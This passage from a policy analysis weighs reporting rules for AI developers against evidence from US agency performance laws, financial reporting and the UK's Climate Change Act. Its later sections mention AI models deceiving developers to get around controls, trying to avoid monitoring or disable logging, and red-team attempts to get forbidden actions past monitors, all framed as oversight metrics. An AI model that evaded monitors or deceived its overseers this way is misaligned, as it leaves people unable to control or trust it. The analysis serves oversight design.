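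Starting in 1997, the audit office periodically surveyed federal managers about what performance information they had and what they did with it. *Ten Years of Results from the Results Act* (Ellig 2010) compiles the answers. Only 18.6% of managers recalled having measures of their programs' outcomes to a great or very great extent in 1994. The share with such measures rose to 55% in 2003 and slipped to 48.9% in 2007.

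Managers' use of performance information grew far less. Between 1997 and 2007, the share who used it to allocate resources rose from 44.8% to 49.8%. Rewarding staff was the only use in the survey that showed a statistically significant increase, from 38% to 51.1% of managers.

Ellig gets a more favourable result when he gives each agency's average answer equal weight, regardless of the agency's size. Almost every use then increased significantly between 2000 and 2007. The result may differ because small agencies improved more than large ones, although the later starting year could also explain part of the difference. Neither calculation shows that the Act caused the increase, since managers might have adopted more measurement anyway.

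Moynihan and Lavertu looked for the Act's effect more directly. In the 2000 survey, 53% of managers said they had been involved in GPRA work, such as developing measures or checking whether the agency had met its goals. In the 2007 survey, 31% said they had been involved in PART reviews. If these routines taught people to manage with data, the managers involved should have used data more than the others.

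The two researchers distinguished between purposeful and passive use of information. Managers use it purposefully when they use it to set priorities, allocate resources, change how work is done, or set expectations for staff and reward them. They use it passively when they use it only to revise the goals and measures, which is roughly what the scheme requires anyway. The statistical models also accounted for the manager's agency, seniority and freedom to make decisions, how committed the leaders seemed, and how hard the work was to measure.

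Involvement in PART or GPRA was associated mainly with passive use of performance information. Managers involved in PART were 12.5 percentage points more likely to say they used this information to refine performance measures, but 3 points less likely to say they used it to reward employees. However, managers involved in either scheme were more likely to use it to change work processes, and those involved in GPRA were more likely to use it to set priorities. Moynihan and Lavertu found no significant effect on most other purposeful uses.

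They suggest two reasons. The first is that both schemes concentrated on creating goals and data. The second is that officials in Congress and the budget office could easily check whether an agency had written a goal or revised a measure, but could not see whether a manager had considered the figures when deciding how to deploy staff, so agencies supplied what their overseers could observe. The same could happen with frontier AI, because a state official can easily tell whether a developer's quarterly summary has arrived, but not whether anyone at the company read it before deciding to release a model.

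These results are persuasive partly because the most obvious bias should have favoured the schemes. Agencies probably chose people who already liked performance measurement to do this work, which would have made involvement look more useful than it was. But Moynihan and Lavertu controlled for the agency, so they in effect compared managers who took part with colleagues in the same agency who did not. If GPRA changed the habits of the whole agency, both groups would have changed and the comparison would not have shown it.

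### Why better reports do not prove the case

Comparing agencies with one another avoids this limitation. In *Has GPRA Increased the Availability and Use of Performance Information?*, Ellig (2009) asked whether managers used data more in agencies that wrote better reports. He measured quality with scores from the Mercatus Center, the George Mason University research centre where he worked. Its researchers rated each yearly report from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria, for a total between 12 and 60. Ellig matched these scores with the managers' answers from 2000 and 2007, giving 46 observations, each for one agency in one year. He allowed for leaders' commitment, the agency's size, ideology and mix of programs, the breadth of its mission, and interest from Congress and the budget office.

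Better reports were associated with more use of performance information. According to Ellig, the share of managers who had or used this information rose by 0.3 to 0.65 percentage points for each extra point on the scorecard. The relationship was significant for six of the nine uses, including allocating resources and setting goals, but not for setting job expectations, rewarding employees or managing contracts.

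The upper end of that range is doubtful. For changing work processes, Ellig lists the same coefficient (0.56) and t-statistic (4.61) for both report quality and leadership. A t-statistic compares the size of an estimate with its uncertainty, so two different variables would rarely match on both numbers. The two coefficients for allocating resources are also identical, at 0.65. These look like copying errors. The other four significant coefficients for use lie between 0.31 and 0.35, which is probably a better guide.

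The relationship is modest on those figures. When an agency's report scores one standard deviation (8.3 points) higher, about 3 percentage points more of its managers use the information for a given purpose. Between the worst and best reports in the sample, the difference in use is about 13 percentage points. Ellig describes a larger effect, of 10 to 22 percentage points, by comparing an agency that produces an average report with one that produces none. But every agency in his data had a report, and even a worthless one would have scored 12, so this comparison goes well beyond the evidence.

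Even a strong correlation would not show that writing better reports led managers to use data. One reason is that the scorecard partly measures use. Four of its 12 criteria concern leadership, and under that heading the researchers judged how well each report showed that managers used performance information to make decisions. An agency could therefore score higher because its managers relied heavily on data.

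Managers' use of data may also improve the reports, because managers who have worked with good data for years can give the report's writers trends, explanations of failures and plans for improvement. Or a third factor, such as a capable statistics office, may produce both good reports and well-informed managers. Ellig found that the other factors he had measured did not predict report quality. This makes those factors less likely explanations, but it does not rule out factors he did not measure.

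His finding that leadership matters even more than report quality has a similar weakness. He tried to isolate the effect of leaders' commitment with a statistical method that requires a variable that affects use only by changing commitment. The only candidate in his model was official certification that an agency linked its senior executives' pay to performance, and this had no detectable effect on commitment. The managers also rated their leaders and reported their own use of data in the same survey. Managers who are generally pleased with their agency may do both more favorably, so the two answers would rise together even if neither caused the other.

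Ellig became more cautious between his two papers. In the first, he concluded that GPRA had "substantially increased" the availability and use of performance information. In the second, he called the results "suggestive rather than definitive" and added that the surveys do not link the use of information to any improvement in what the programs achieved.

To find out whether reporting improves management, researchers would need to compare agencies that had to report with similar ones that did not. Congress made this nearly impossible by applying the Act to almost the whole federal government. An AI law that started with some developers and added comparable ones a few years later would be much easier to evaluate.

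The wider research on performance systems has not filled the gap. Moynihan, in *Measuring and Encouraging Performance Information Use in Government*, a chapter in a World Bank handbook, calls the evidence on whether these systems cause governments to perform better "remarkably thin". This is why researchers often study whether officials use the information. Data can improve a program only if someone acts on it, though acting on it does not guarantee better results.

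In a randomised trial on a narrower question, Moynihan and Simon Andersen found that school principals were more likely to download performance data when they had more authority over hiring and when the data let them compare their school with others. The same information may attract more interest when readers can use it to make a decision. But the trial measured downloads, which can overstate or understate use. A principal can download a file without learning anything from it, while a senior official who reorganises a department after reading a report once will barely change the download figures.

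Moynihan also describes two kinds of use that reformers don't want. Officials use data politically when they select and present it to make their organisation look good. They use it perversely when they improve the figures at the expense of the goal, for example by taking on only the easiest cases or inventing data. Perverse use is more likely when money, careers or reputations depend on an indicator that measures only part of the goal. A legislature that simply told developers to use their safety data more could get any of these kinds of use.

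Agencies seem to have become better at writing reports, but how much better is uncertain. Their average score rose about 15%, from 31 in fiscal 1999 to 36 in fiscal 2008, while the Mercatus researchers were making their standards stricter. Ellig estimates that the true improvement was about 75%. He had four of the best 1999 reports scored again under the 2008 standards, found that they lost a third of their points, and assumed that every other 1999 report would have lost a third too. But the four agencies that wrote those reports improved by 9%, 37%, 71% and 74%, all below his estimated average. Some of the improvement may also have come from agencies learning what the researchers looked for, since by the end about half of the 24 agencies were asking them for advice each year.

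### Whether Congress used it

Congress had asked for all this information but mostly ignored it. Ellig reports that Donald Moynihan searched 3,257 pages of spending bills, committee reports and hearings for references to performance. He found 109 places where legislators asked agencies for more data and only 47 where anyone mentioned what a program had achieved. Nine of these cited a number. He found no discussion in which legislators used the information themselves.

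Some committees resisted. In 2003, the budget office told agencies to organise their budget requests around goals and results. The House Appropriations Committee told the Department of Veterans Affairs to keep "performance-based" material out of its request. The department submitted a restructured budget anyway, and the committee called it a "wasteful practice". Committees accepted the proposed new accounts from only one agency, NASA. A budget official said the reform had given one committee "a lot of paper but nothing they found useful".

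The committees had practical reasons for this. They decided how much to give each program, but the new documents grouped spending by strategic goals that cut across programs. Some staff complained that the agencies had removed figures they relied on, such as workload and unit costs, or that there was too much text. Others doubted that the goals would last beyond the next strategic plan. An official who writes California's first incident report could avoid some of these problems by asking the relevant committees beforehand which decisions they expect to make and what they need to know.

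Political incentives also matter, and better formatting will not change them. Ellig argues that members of spending committees often represent districts that benefit from a program, so they gain little by proving that it doesn't work. Closing a military base, for example, loses the local member votes, while the benefits of efficient government are spread across all voters. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI safety. A catastrophe would harm people in every district, which weakens the local motive to ignore problems, but legislators in districts with large AI companies might still prefer not to investigate.

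The president had different incentives, and his staff did use the ratings they had created. In the 2004 budget, each additional point on a PART assessment was associated with a recommended increase of about 1.07% for small programs that needed yearly funding, but the scores explained only about 15% of the variation in the recommendations. Another analysis of the same budget found that higher scores led to larger proposed increases for programs in departments associated with the Democrats, but had no effect or a negative effect in departments associated with the Republicans. This pattern had largely disappeared by the following year.

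For fiscal 2006, the president proposed cutting 86% of the programs rated ineffective, and Congress cut 79%. The next year, he proposed cutting 75%, but Congress cut 30% and increased funding for another 30%. Even in the first year, legislators may have agreed with him without reading the ratings, since only about 6% of committee reports in that Congress contained anything related to PART.

Legislators' interest might nonetheless influence agencies. Ellig found that leaders seemed less committed to results in agencies where more managers saw a lack of congressional interest as an obstacle. This correlation has the same weaknesses as his others. If it is causal, a committee could improve the reports it receives by occasionally asking about one.

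### What changed after 2010

By 2010, Congress had accepted much of this criticism. Agencies had put a great deal of effort into producing data and very little into using it, so the revised Act required their leaders to choose a few goals and discuss them every quarter.

Early work by Moynihan and Lavertu found that managers were more likely to use performance data if they regularly discussed it with colleagues and supervisors, or if they could see what action the figures implied. But the two researchers warned that people would become defensive if the quarterly meetings turned into formal occasions for allocating blame. Moynihan reports that his later work with Alexander Kroll found more use of performance information among managers who had experienced well-run quarterly reviews. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a well-run agency probably holds better meetings and also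 uses data more. According to GAO, managers in a 2020 survey reported significantly more use of performance information in decisions than in earlier surveys.

Public reporting under the scheme has been less reliable. The Office of Management and Budget is responsible for setting and reporting on cross-agency goals, which cover problems that no single agency can solve. It announced the most recent set in August 2022, several months after the legal deadline. GAO found that the goals covered only three of the five management areas the law requires, leaving out information technology and federal property.

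At least one of the goals could not be assessed. The budget office promised that by the end of fiscal 2024, every major provider of federal services would have staff with the skills to improve customers' experience, but it did not say which skills it meant or how to measure them.

GAO found in April 2023 that the budget office had failed, under several administrations, to publish regular progress updates. GAO recommended consistent quarterly reports, and the budget office then published them on schedule for a year. This is only one example, but it shows an outside auditor checking whether reports had appeared and getting a response.

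GAO has made 114 recommendations about the 2010 Act. Agencies fully implemented 51 of the 53 addressed to them, and the other two are no longer open. The budget office received the remaining 61 and had not fully implemented 18 of them as of July 2025. Eleven of those 18 concern an inventory of all federal programs, which the Act called for and which is still incomplete. These figures measure how often officials took GAO's advice, not whether public services improved as a result.

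A change of president can also interrupt the reports. The 2022 goals ended with the Biden administration in January 2025. GAO had found it difficult to tell what previous sets of goals had achieved by the time they ended, because earlier updates were irregular. Congress responded in December 2024 with the Federal Agency Performance Act, which requires a report on the goals at the end of each period, plans for achieving them within a single presidential term, and publication of the next set by February 2026. National AI strategies face the same problem, since a government that inherits its predecessor's three-year plan has little reason to report on it unless the law requires it to.

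## Choosing how often to report

The Results Act requires plans every few years, reports every year and progress meetings every quarter. Anyone designing a reporting duty for AI developers has to choose among the same intervals. The choice depends mostly on how fast the subject of the report changes and what readers can still do about it when the report arrives.

### What each interval can show

| Interval | What it can show | What it costs | Who can use it |
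|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days after an event | One event, often before anyone understands its cause | Staff on call, and corrections later | An emergency agency or regulator that can act at once |
| Quarterly | What a developer is doing now, including with unreleased models | Four rounds of drafting and approval a year | A regulator with technical staff |
| Yearly | Whether a year's work matched earlier promises | One larger round, but older information | A legislature, or researchers comparing developers |
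| Every few years | Whether a strategy is working | Little drafting, but mistakes last longer | A government deciding whether to change course |

More frequent reporting takes more work, though not in proportion to the number of reports. A developer that files every quarter can reuse much of its last text, but its lawyers and managers must still approve each version. It also takes more of the government's time. Suppose ten developers file internal-use summaries with one state, and an official needs two working days to read each summary and write questions about it. Quarterly filing would take 80 of the official's working days each year, and yearly filing would take 20. A state that cannot spare the 80 days gains little from asking for quarterly reports.

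Frequent reports are also a poor guide to trends in rare events. If a state receives reports of four critical safety incidents a year on average, and the incidents are unrelated, there is about a 37% chance that any given quarter will have none, even if safety has not improved. The chance that a whole year will have none is about 2%. A legislator who compared one quarter with the next would mostly see random variation.

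### How old the information is when it arrives

The reporting delay is the time between an event and the filing of the periodic report that covers it. Suppose a rule sets reporting periods of T days and makes each report due L days after the period ends. Readers then wait L days to learn of an event on the last day of the period, and L + T days to learn of one on the first day. If an event is equally likely on any day, the mean delay is halfway between these, at L + T/2.

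New York's guidance gives developers 30 days after each quarter to report. The table below uses 90 days for a yearly report, but only as an illustration.

| Schedule | Filing deadline (L) | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 30 days | 76 days | 121 days |
| Half-yearly | 30 days | 121 days | 213 days |
| Yearly | 90 days | 273 days | 455 days |

Moving the deadline a day earlier shortens both delays by a day, while cutting a day from the reporting period shortens the mean delay by only half a day. But even if developers filed yearly reports on the last day of the year, the mean delay would be about 183 days, more than twice the mean for quarterly reports.

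The mean is calculated as if events happen at random times, but a developer can often choose when they happen. A developer that starts using a powerful model internally on the first day of a quarter gets the longest delay the schedule allows.

Whether a delay of several months matters depends on how fast the models change. Researchers measure progress partly by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. If that time doubles every four months, it grows about 2-fold over the longest delay under quarterly reporting and about 13-fold over the longest delay under yearly reporting.

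The four-month figure is close to the 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute gives in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. It is based on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses tasks that models complete half the time, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. At those rates, growth over the longest delay under yearly reporting would be 35-fold and 5-fold, respectively.

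METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have already reached that limit. The multiplier is therefore very uncertain, and a model that can complete tasks 13 times as long is not 13 times as dangerous. But even at the slowest of these rates, a yearly report is a poor way to find out what developers are doing with their newest models.

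A yearly report would also cover several generations of models. Anthropic released at least six Claude models between February and September 2026: Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 three weeks after 9to5Mac reported the launch of Fable 5.1. If a report on 2026 were due at the end of March 2027, its information about Opus 4.6 would be more than a year old. Until then, outsiders would have the transparency reports but no account of how the company used each model internally before release.

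### The case for longer intervals

Frequent reporting can do harm if it leads people to favour whatever will show results before the next report. Most of the evidence comes from companies' financial accounts, because regulators have changed the required frequency several times.

Suppose a company builds a factory that will take two years to pay off. Its first few quarterly results look poor, and the share price falls because investors cannot tell whether the company has invested the money wisely or wasted it. A manager whose pay or job depends on the share price will expect this and may decide not to build. Nobody gains, because investors understand the temptation and value the company lower for it. But a manager who resisted would still look worse each quarter than one who gave in.

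*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) tested this idea on American companies between 1950 and 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, required yearly reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Some stock exchanges demanded quarterly reports earlier. Companies therefore switched to more frequent reporting at different times, so the researchers could compare how investment changed at companies that had just switched and at companies that had not.

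Companies that switched to more frequent reports cut their yearly investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets. The average company invested about 9% of its assets a year, so this was a cut of roughly a sixth to a fifth. The reduction lasted at least five years.

The evidence fits short-sightedness better than the possibility that closer scrutiny stopped managers from wasting money. Productivity and sales growth fell too, and the investment cuts came mainly in industries where investments take longer to pay off. The comparison assumes that the two groups of companies would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is plausible because their investment had moved together before the switch. Kraft and colleagues lacked the data to study spending on research and development, which would have been the closest parallel to long-term safety research.

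A later change in the UK had a different result. From 2007 to 2014, UK companies had to publish a statement between their half-yearly accounts. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared companies that started doing so because of the rule with those that already reported quarterly by choice. It found no effect on capital spending, research and development, or intangible assets such as patents. The result held when later years replaced the financial crisis years in the analysis.

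The two studies can be reconciled because the UK regulator asked companies only to explain important events and describe their financial position in general terms. According to Kraft and colleagues, an earlier version of the UK study found that 94% of the companies forced to report left out quarterly sales and earnings. Without a quarterly profit figure, investors had less to overreact to. The UK results suggest that frequent descriptive reports do little harm to investment, but they are weak evidence about the effects of publishing financial figures that often.

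The UK rule may also have made some reports worse. Among companies that had already chosen to report quarterly, the share giving figures for both sales and earnings fell from 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that companies saw the regulator accept vaguer statements and decided they could stop giving figures. They had no comparison group for this finding, and the financial crisis may explain part of the fall. But if a legislature requires a quarterly summary without specifying its contents, careful developers could similarly start reporting less than they used to volunteer.

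The argument about short-sightedness applies only partly to AI. It depends on investors reacting to each report, and they never see a developer's confidential internal-use summaries. The danger would be greater with a public quarterly score, such as the number of dangerous-capability tests completed. A safety team might then put off a two-year research project in favour of tests it could finish within the quarter. But more frequent reporting may sometimes improve how companies manage risk. Nallareddy and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Balakrishnan and Ertan that associated it with better loan portfolios at banks.

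More frequent reports don't always inform readers sooner, either. In *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, Butler, Kraft and Weiss examined 28,824 observations of reporting frequency from 1950 to 1973 and found little difference between quarterly and half-yearly reporters in how fast share prices reflected accounting information. Investors can probably learn much of this information from other sources, such as news about a company's customers and competitors. A state official has few other ways to learn how a developer uses an unreleased model, so the finding is a weak argument for less frequent safety reports.

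### The American dispute over half-yearly accounts

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed making quarterly reports optional, after asking for views on less frequent reporting in 2018 and holding a discussion in 2019. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), a company would choose once a year by ticking a box on its annual report, and could not switch during that year. A company that chose half-yearly reporting would file one report in place of three quarterly ones, with the same kinds of information, within 40 or 45 days depending on its regulatory category.

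With a 40-day deadline, the mean delay for events in the first half of the year would rise from about 86 days to 131, and the longest from 131 days to 222. Supporters of the change think the savings justify the longer delays. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* lists the benefits the SEC expects, including lower compliance costs and more time for strategy and new products, especially at small companies. That argument is weaker for large frontier developers, which can afford frequent reports.

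Opponents of less frequent reporting worry that small investors would be left uninformed. The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* points out that professional investors can buy other data about a company, while small investors depend more on its reports. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports similar warnings from the CFA Institute and two other professional bodies, which also expect higher costs for financial advisers and their clients.

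The SEC (2026) asked for comments by July 6. Shortly before that date, the Daily Upside counted roughly 37,000, including pre-written campaign letters. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) puts the total above 200,000, with 99% opposed. Keep It Quarterly is a campaign group with an interest in a high count, and form letters are better evidence of how well a campaign is organised than of how good its argument is. The rule was still a proposal in late November, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), which said that final rules on some of the agency's projects were likely in early 2027.

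Even if the SEC adopts the rule, most large companies may keep reporting quarterly. Mondaq expects them to because investors expect quarterly reports and loan agreements often require them. The UK's experience supports this prediction. By October 2016, nearly two years after the UK regulator dropped its rule, only 45 of the companies that Nallareddy and colleagues studied, or 9%, had stopped reporting quarterly. Those that stopped were more likely to lose coverage from financial analysts. Shareholders can sell their shares if a company tells them too little, so they can press it to keep reporting often even when the law doesn't require it. The state officials who read AI developers' confidential summaries have no comparable leverage.

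### Long targets and yearly reports in the UK's Climate Change Act

Long and short intervals can work together if each has its own purpose. The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 combines a long-term goal, now net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, with legal limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, for each five-year period. The government sets each budget about 12 years before it begins. Every year, an independent committee tells Parliament whether the country is on course, and the government must reply.

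The 2026 cycle shows how these parts fit together. The government had to set the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, by the end of June (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*). On June 2, ministers proposed cutting emissions by about 87% from 1990 levels. The committee published its yearly progress report on June 24, the day Parliament was due to vote on that proposal. *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change* of the Act required the government to reply to the report by October 15. MPs arranged to question the committee's chief executive before then, on September 9 (Environmental Audit Committee, *Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026).

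The five-year budgets give companies time to plan and make it harder for a government to leave all the difficult emissions cuts to its successors. The yearly report warns Parliament before a five-year period has ended in failure. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), for example, covered past emissions and also assessed whether the government's plans were good enough to meet its separate international target for 2030. It found credible plans for 44% of the necessary cuts and no plans for 17%. It also tracked early signs of trouble, such as slower growth in heat pump installations.

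Looking ahead in this way partly makes up for slow reporting. Emissions from January 2025 first appeared in a progress report almost 18 months later, and the government's reply was not due for nearly four months after that. This delay is tolerable for national emissions, which fell by only 1.8% in 2025, but it would be much too long for a technology whose capabilities may double in four months.

The advisers' report also shows why readers need several years of figures. Emissions from surface transport rose by 2.7% in 2025, but emissions from cars were 12% lower than in 2019, even though people drove almost as far. Yearly reports can show both the recent setback and the longer trend, provided they use the same measures each year.

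The country met its first three carbon budgets under the Act, covering 2008 to 2022, and in 2025 its emissions were half their 1990 level. This does not prove that the Act caused the cuts. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where renewable power replaced coal, and cheaper technology or European rules might have caused some of that shift without the Act. More recently, the closure of blast furnaces at one steelworks accounted for much of the fall in industrial emissions, and high energy prices may have reduced heating. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Act, and whether a country meets its targets also depends on how demanding they are.

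Two of the budgets also show how a long-term target can go out of date. The government set the budgets for 2023 to 2027 and 2028 to 2032 before it adopted the net zero goal. The Climate Change Committee expects the country to meet the first easily and sees credible policies for meeting the second, but says that only meeting them would leave the country off track for net zero by 2050. An AI developer's multi-year commitment could go out of date in the same way, so it will need a way to become stricter when the developer's models improve faster than expected.

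The government's duty to reply is limited. Ministers must answer the committee's points but need not accept them, and they can extend the deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament rejects it. *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) moved that year's deadline from October 15 to October 31. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) appeared in March 2023, more than five months after the usual date.

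In November 2026, MPs on the ESNZ Committee, which oversees energy and climate policy, were still complaining that the government had failed to act on the advisers' recommendations. Elections could also interrupt the cycle. Beament reports that the Conservatives and Reform UK have promised to abandon net zero policies.

A legislature that copied this design for AI would have to speed it up. It could keep multi-year goals for slow work, such as improving the security of model weights, and ask for progress reports every quarter. The government would also have to reply sooner. In 2026, ministers had 113 days to reply to the progress report. With quarterly reports, a government that took that long would still be preparing its reply when the next report arrived.

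### Letting developers propose their own schedule

California allows a large frontier developer to replace the three-month interval for its internal-use summaries with "another reasonable schedule". A developer may have good reason to want one, for example if it assesses risks when it finishes training a model, which could fall in the middle of a quarter, or if it wants to file in several states on the same date.

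The longest delay depends mostly on the reporting interval, which the developer chooses. If it reported yearly, 90 days after the end of the year, the longest delay would be 455 days, compared with 121 under New York's standard timetable. The California Legislature did not say what makes a schedule reasonable or set a maximum interval, and a developer does not have to tell the public which schedule it has chosen.

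The SEC's proposal would also let companies choose, but only between two options. A company would have to announce its choice publicly and keep to it for a year, and its investors could react. California gives developers an open-ended choice that the readers of their summaries cannot refuse, so the clause is too generous as it stands.

New York's version is better because the state must agree to any alternative, but officials who approve schedules one by one may gradually approve longer ones. They could guard against this by announcing a maximum interval of six months, the European Code's interval for updating reports on the most capable models. With a 30-day deadline, the longest delay would then be 213 days. They could also require an extra summary whenever a developer starts using a much more capable model internally. Publishing each agreed schedule, but not the summaries, would let legislators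 ask whether a summary was overdue.

California's office cannot impose such conditions under current law. It could still publish what it considers reasonable, which would give developers a standard to follow and the Attorney General something to cite if a developer chose to report every two years.

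## Writing commitments and targets that an outsider can check

A developer can report on time every quarter without making a claim that could be proven false. For example, "We continue to strengthen our safeguards" is still just as hard to disprove a quarter later.

### The parts of a measurable target

Suppose a developer lets its AI models propose changes to the code it uses to train new models, and promises to "improve human oversight" of this work. A measurable version, with invented figures, might read: "By June 30, 2027, a human expert will read at least 90% of these changes before they take effect, up from 70% in the last quarter of 2026. We will calculate this percentage from our code-review records. If we fall short, our models will lose permission to change training code until we reach 90%."

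| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity or test | An expert reads at least 90% of changes | The developer can call any improvement a success |
| Baseline | 70% in the last quarter of 2026 | Readers cannot tell whether the target requires any work |
| Date | June 30, 2027 | The developer can always say it is still working on it |
| Data source | Code-review records | The developer can pick whichever figures look best |
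| Consequence if missed | Models lose permission to change training code | Missing the target costs nothing |

An outsider needs at least the test, the date and the data source to judge whether the developer met the target. The consequence of missing a target can be as mild as having to publish an explanation within 30 days, which would at least keep the miss from going unnoticed. Some targets work better as a pass-or-fail test than as a number. For example, a developer could commit that a hired team of attackers will fail to copy a model's weights in a two-week exercise.

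A target's usefulness also depends on whether it measures an activity, an output or an outcome. An activity is the work people do, such as training reviewers. An output is what the work produces, such as reviewed changes, and an outcome is the effect the work is meant to have, such as fewer dangerous faults in new models. A developer has most control over its activities, but readers learn least from them, because a company can train many reviewers and still miss dangerous faults. Outcomes matter most, and governments set targets for them where they can measure the result every year, as with the UK's carbon budgets, but catastrophic risk is much harder to measure.

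### Counting harm that almost never happens

If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance that none of them caused one in two years would be about 82%. If better safety practices cut each developer's annual risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to 98%. Two years without a catastrophe would be likely either way, so it would be very weak evidence that the practices worked.

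Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem. To be 95% confident that a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1%, an analyst would need about 300 developer-years without one, which is equivalent to 30 years of records from ten companies. The models and safeguards would have changed many times by then, so the early records would be weak evidence about the risk in later years.

Counting less serious events would give readers more information, but California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves most of them out. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection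 noted that late amendments had narrowed some categories to events that cause harm. A developer might have nothing to report if its weights were stolen but no one was injured, even though the theft would be a serious security failure.

Developers therefore have to set most of their targets for outputs and test results, and explain how meeting those targets would plausibly reduce the risk. A single count can still mislead. If a company reports 12 attempts by its models to avoid monitoring, up from 4, the models may be trying more often, or the monitors may be catching more of the attempts. Readers could tell these apart more easily if the company also reported how many staged attempts its monitors caught in each period.

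### What California asks developers to write

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters, but does not require any particular approach. One is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. A developer could describe its approach either by writing, "We engage external experts where appropriate," or by promising that two organisations with no financial interest in the company will each test every new frontier model for four weeks before release.

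The Assembly committee read the bill as asking developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could arguably comply by stating that it uses no outside assessors. Critics could at least use such a clear statement. A vague answer is worse for readers because it sounds like a commitment.

The law also gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer must comply with its published framework, so if it promises four weeks of outside testing and allows only three, it breaks the law. It could hardly break a promise to use experts "where appropriate". The ban on false or misleading statements has a similar effect because it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A vague statement is much easier to defend on those grounds than a number that turned out to be wrong.

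A serious argument for leaving developers this freedom is that methods of testing AI models change quickly, so a test written into a statute could be useless within a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, says the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. But a legislature could require specific commitments without choosing them, by asking each developer to give a test, a date and a data source for each of the ten matters, or explain why it cannot.

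The quarterly duty is even looser, because the California Legislature required a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use without saying which models or risks an assessment must cover, what evidence it must use, or how detailed the summary must be. A developer might comply by writing, "We assessed the internal use of our models this quarter and concluded that catastrophic risk remains low." According to the Assembly committee, the bill originally required developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, so only a few officials will be able to object to an uninformative one.

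### Rewriting a quarterly summary

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives officials 15 questions to ask about models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core systems. The questions also cover models that customers can use, because releasing a model publicly does not make its internal use less risky.

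The questions cover what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs the work. Charnock and colleagues would start with four that they consider especially useful and least burdensome:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for and how it plans to respond;
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards it has in place;
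- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The table applies these questions, and three of the others, to a summary for July to September. The summary and all the names and figures are invented.

| Vague summary | Checkable version | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "We use our models for a range of engineering tasks." | Staff used Model X to write training code, run evaluations and generate training data. Its longest run without human direction was 9 hours. | Activity logs |
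| "Its capabilities are broadly in line with our public models." | Model X completed 61% of the tasks in a named hacking test on September 12. Our best public model completed 44%. | Test results and settings |
| "Training code is subject to appropriate human review." | Experts read 620 of 1,000 changes before they took effect (62%), down from 71% last quarter. Automated tests checked the rest. | Code-review records |
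| "We have robust monitoring." | Monitors covered 97% of sessions with Model X. The other 3% ran on a research system without monitoring. | Session and monitoring logs |
| "We regularly test our safeguards." | In August, our testers made 200 attempts to get forbidden actions past the monitors. Eleven succeeded, and we have fixed the cause of eight. | Test report and repair records |
| "We respond promptly to concerning behaviour." | We suspend a model's access within one hour of confirming an attempt to disable logging. This happened twice, and we took 40 minutes and 3 hours. | Incident records |

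The right-hand version is less flattering, but it lets an official ask why review fell from 71% to 62%, when the company will fix the other three weaknesses, and why one suspension took three hours. The vague version gives the official nothing specific to ask about. Specific statements also make California's ban on false statements more useful, because the records can show that 62% was wrong but can hardly show that review was not "appropriate".

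Most of these items are disclosures, which become targets only when the developer promises a future value. If the developer reports the same figures each quarter, officials will have a baseline for proposing targets. They would have to require the same definitions every time, because a developer could raise its review rate by deciding that some changes no longer count.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly change how they use their models. When little has changed, a developer could mostly reaffirm its earlier report. This would save work, but it would also make it easy to copy an old report without checking it, so officials should still ask for new figures each time.

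The researchers acknowledge that some disclosures could do harm. A company that learns how much computing power a rival has moved to automated research may feel pressure to do the same, and details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. They propose that developers publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the models, though they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. Their view of those incentives seems optimistic, since a developer with poor safeguards has a reason to hide them.

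### Promises that change between reports

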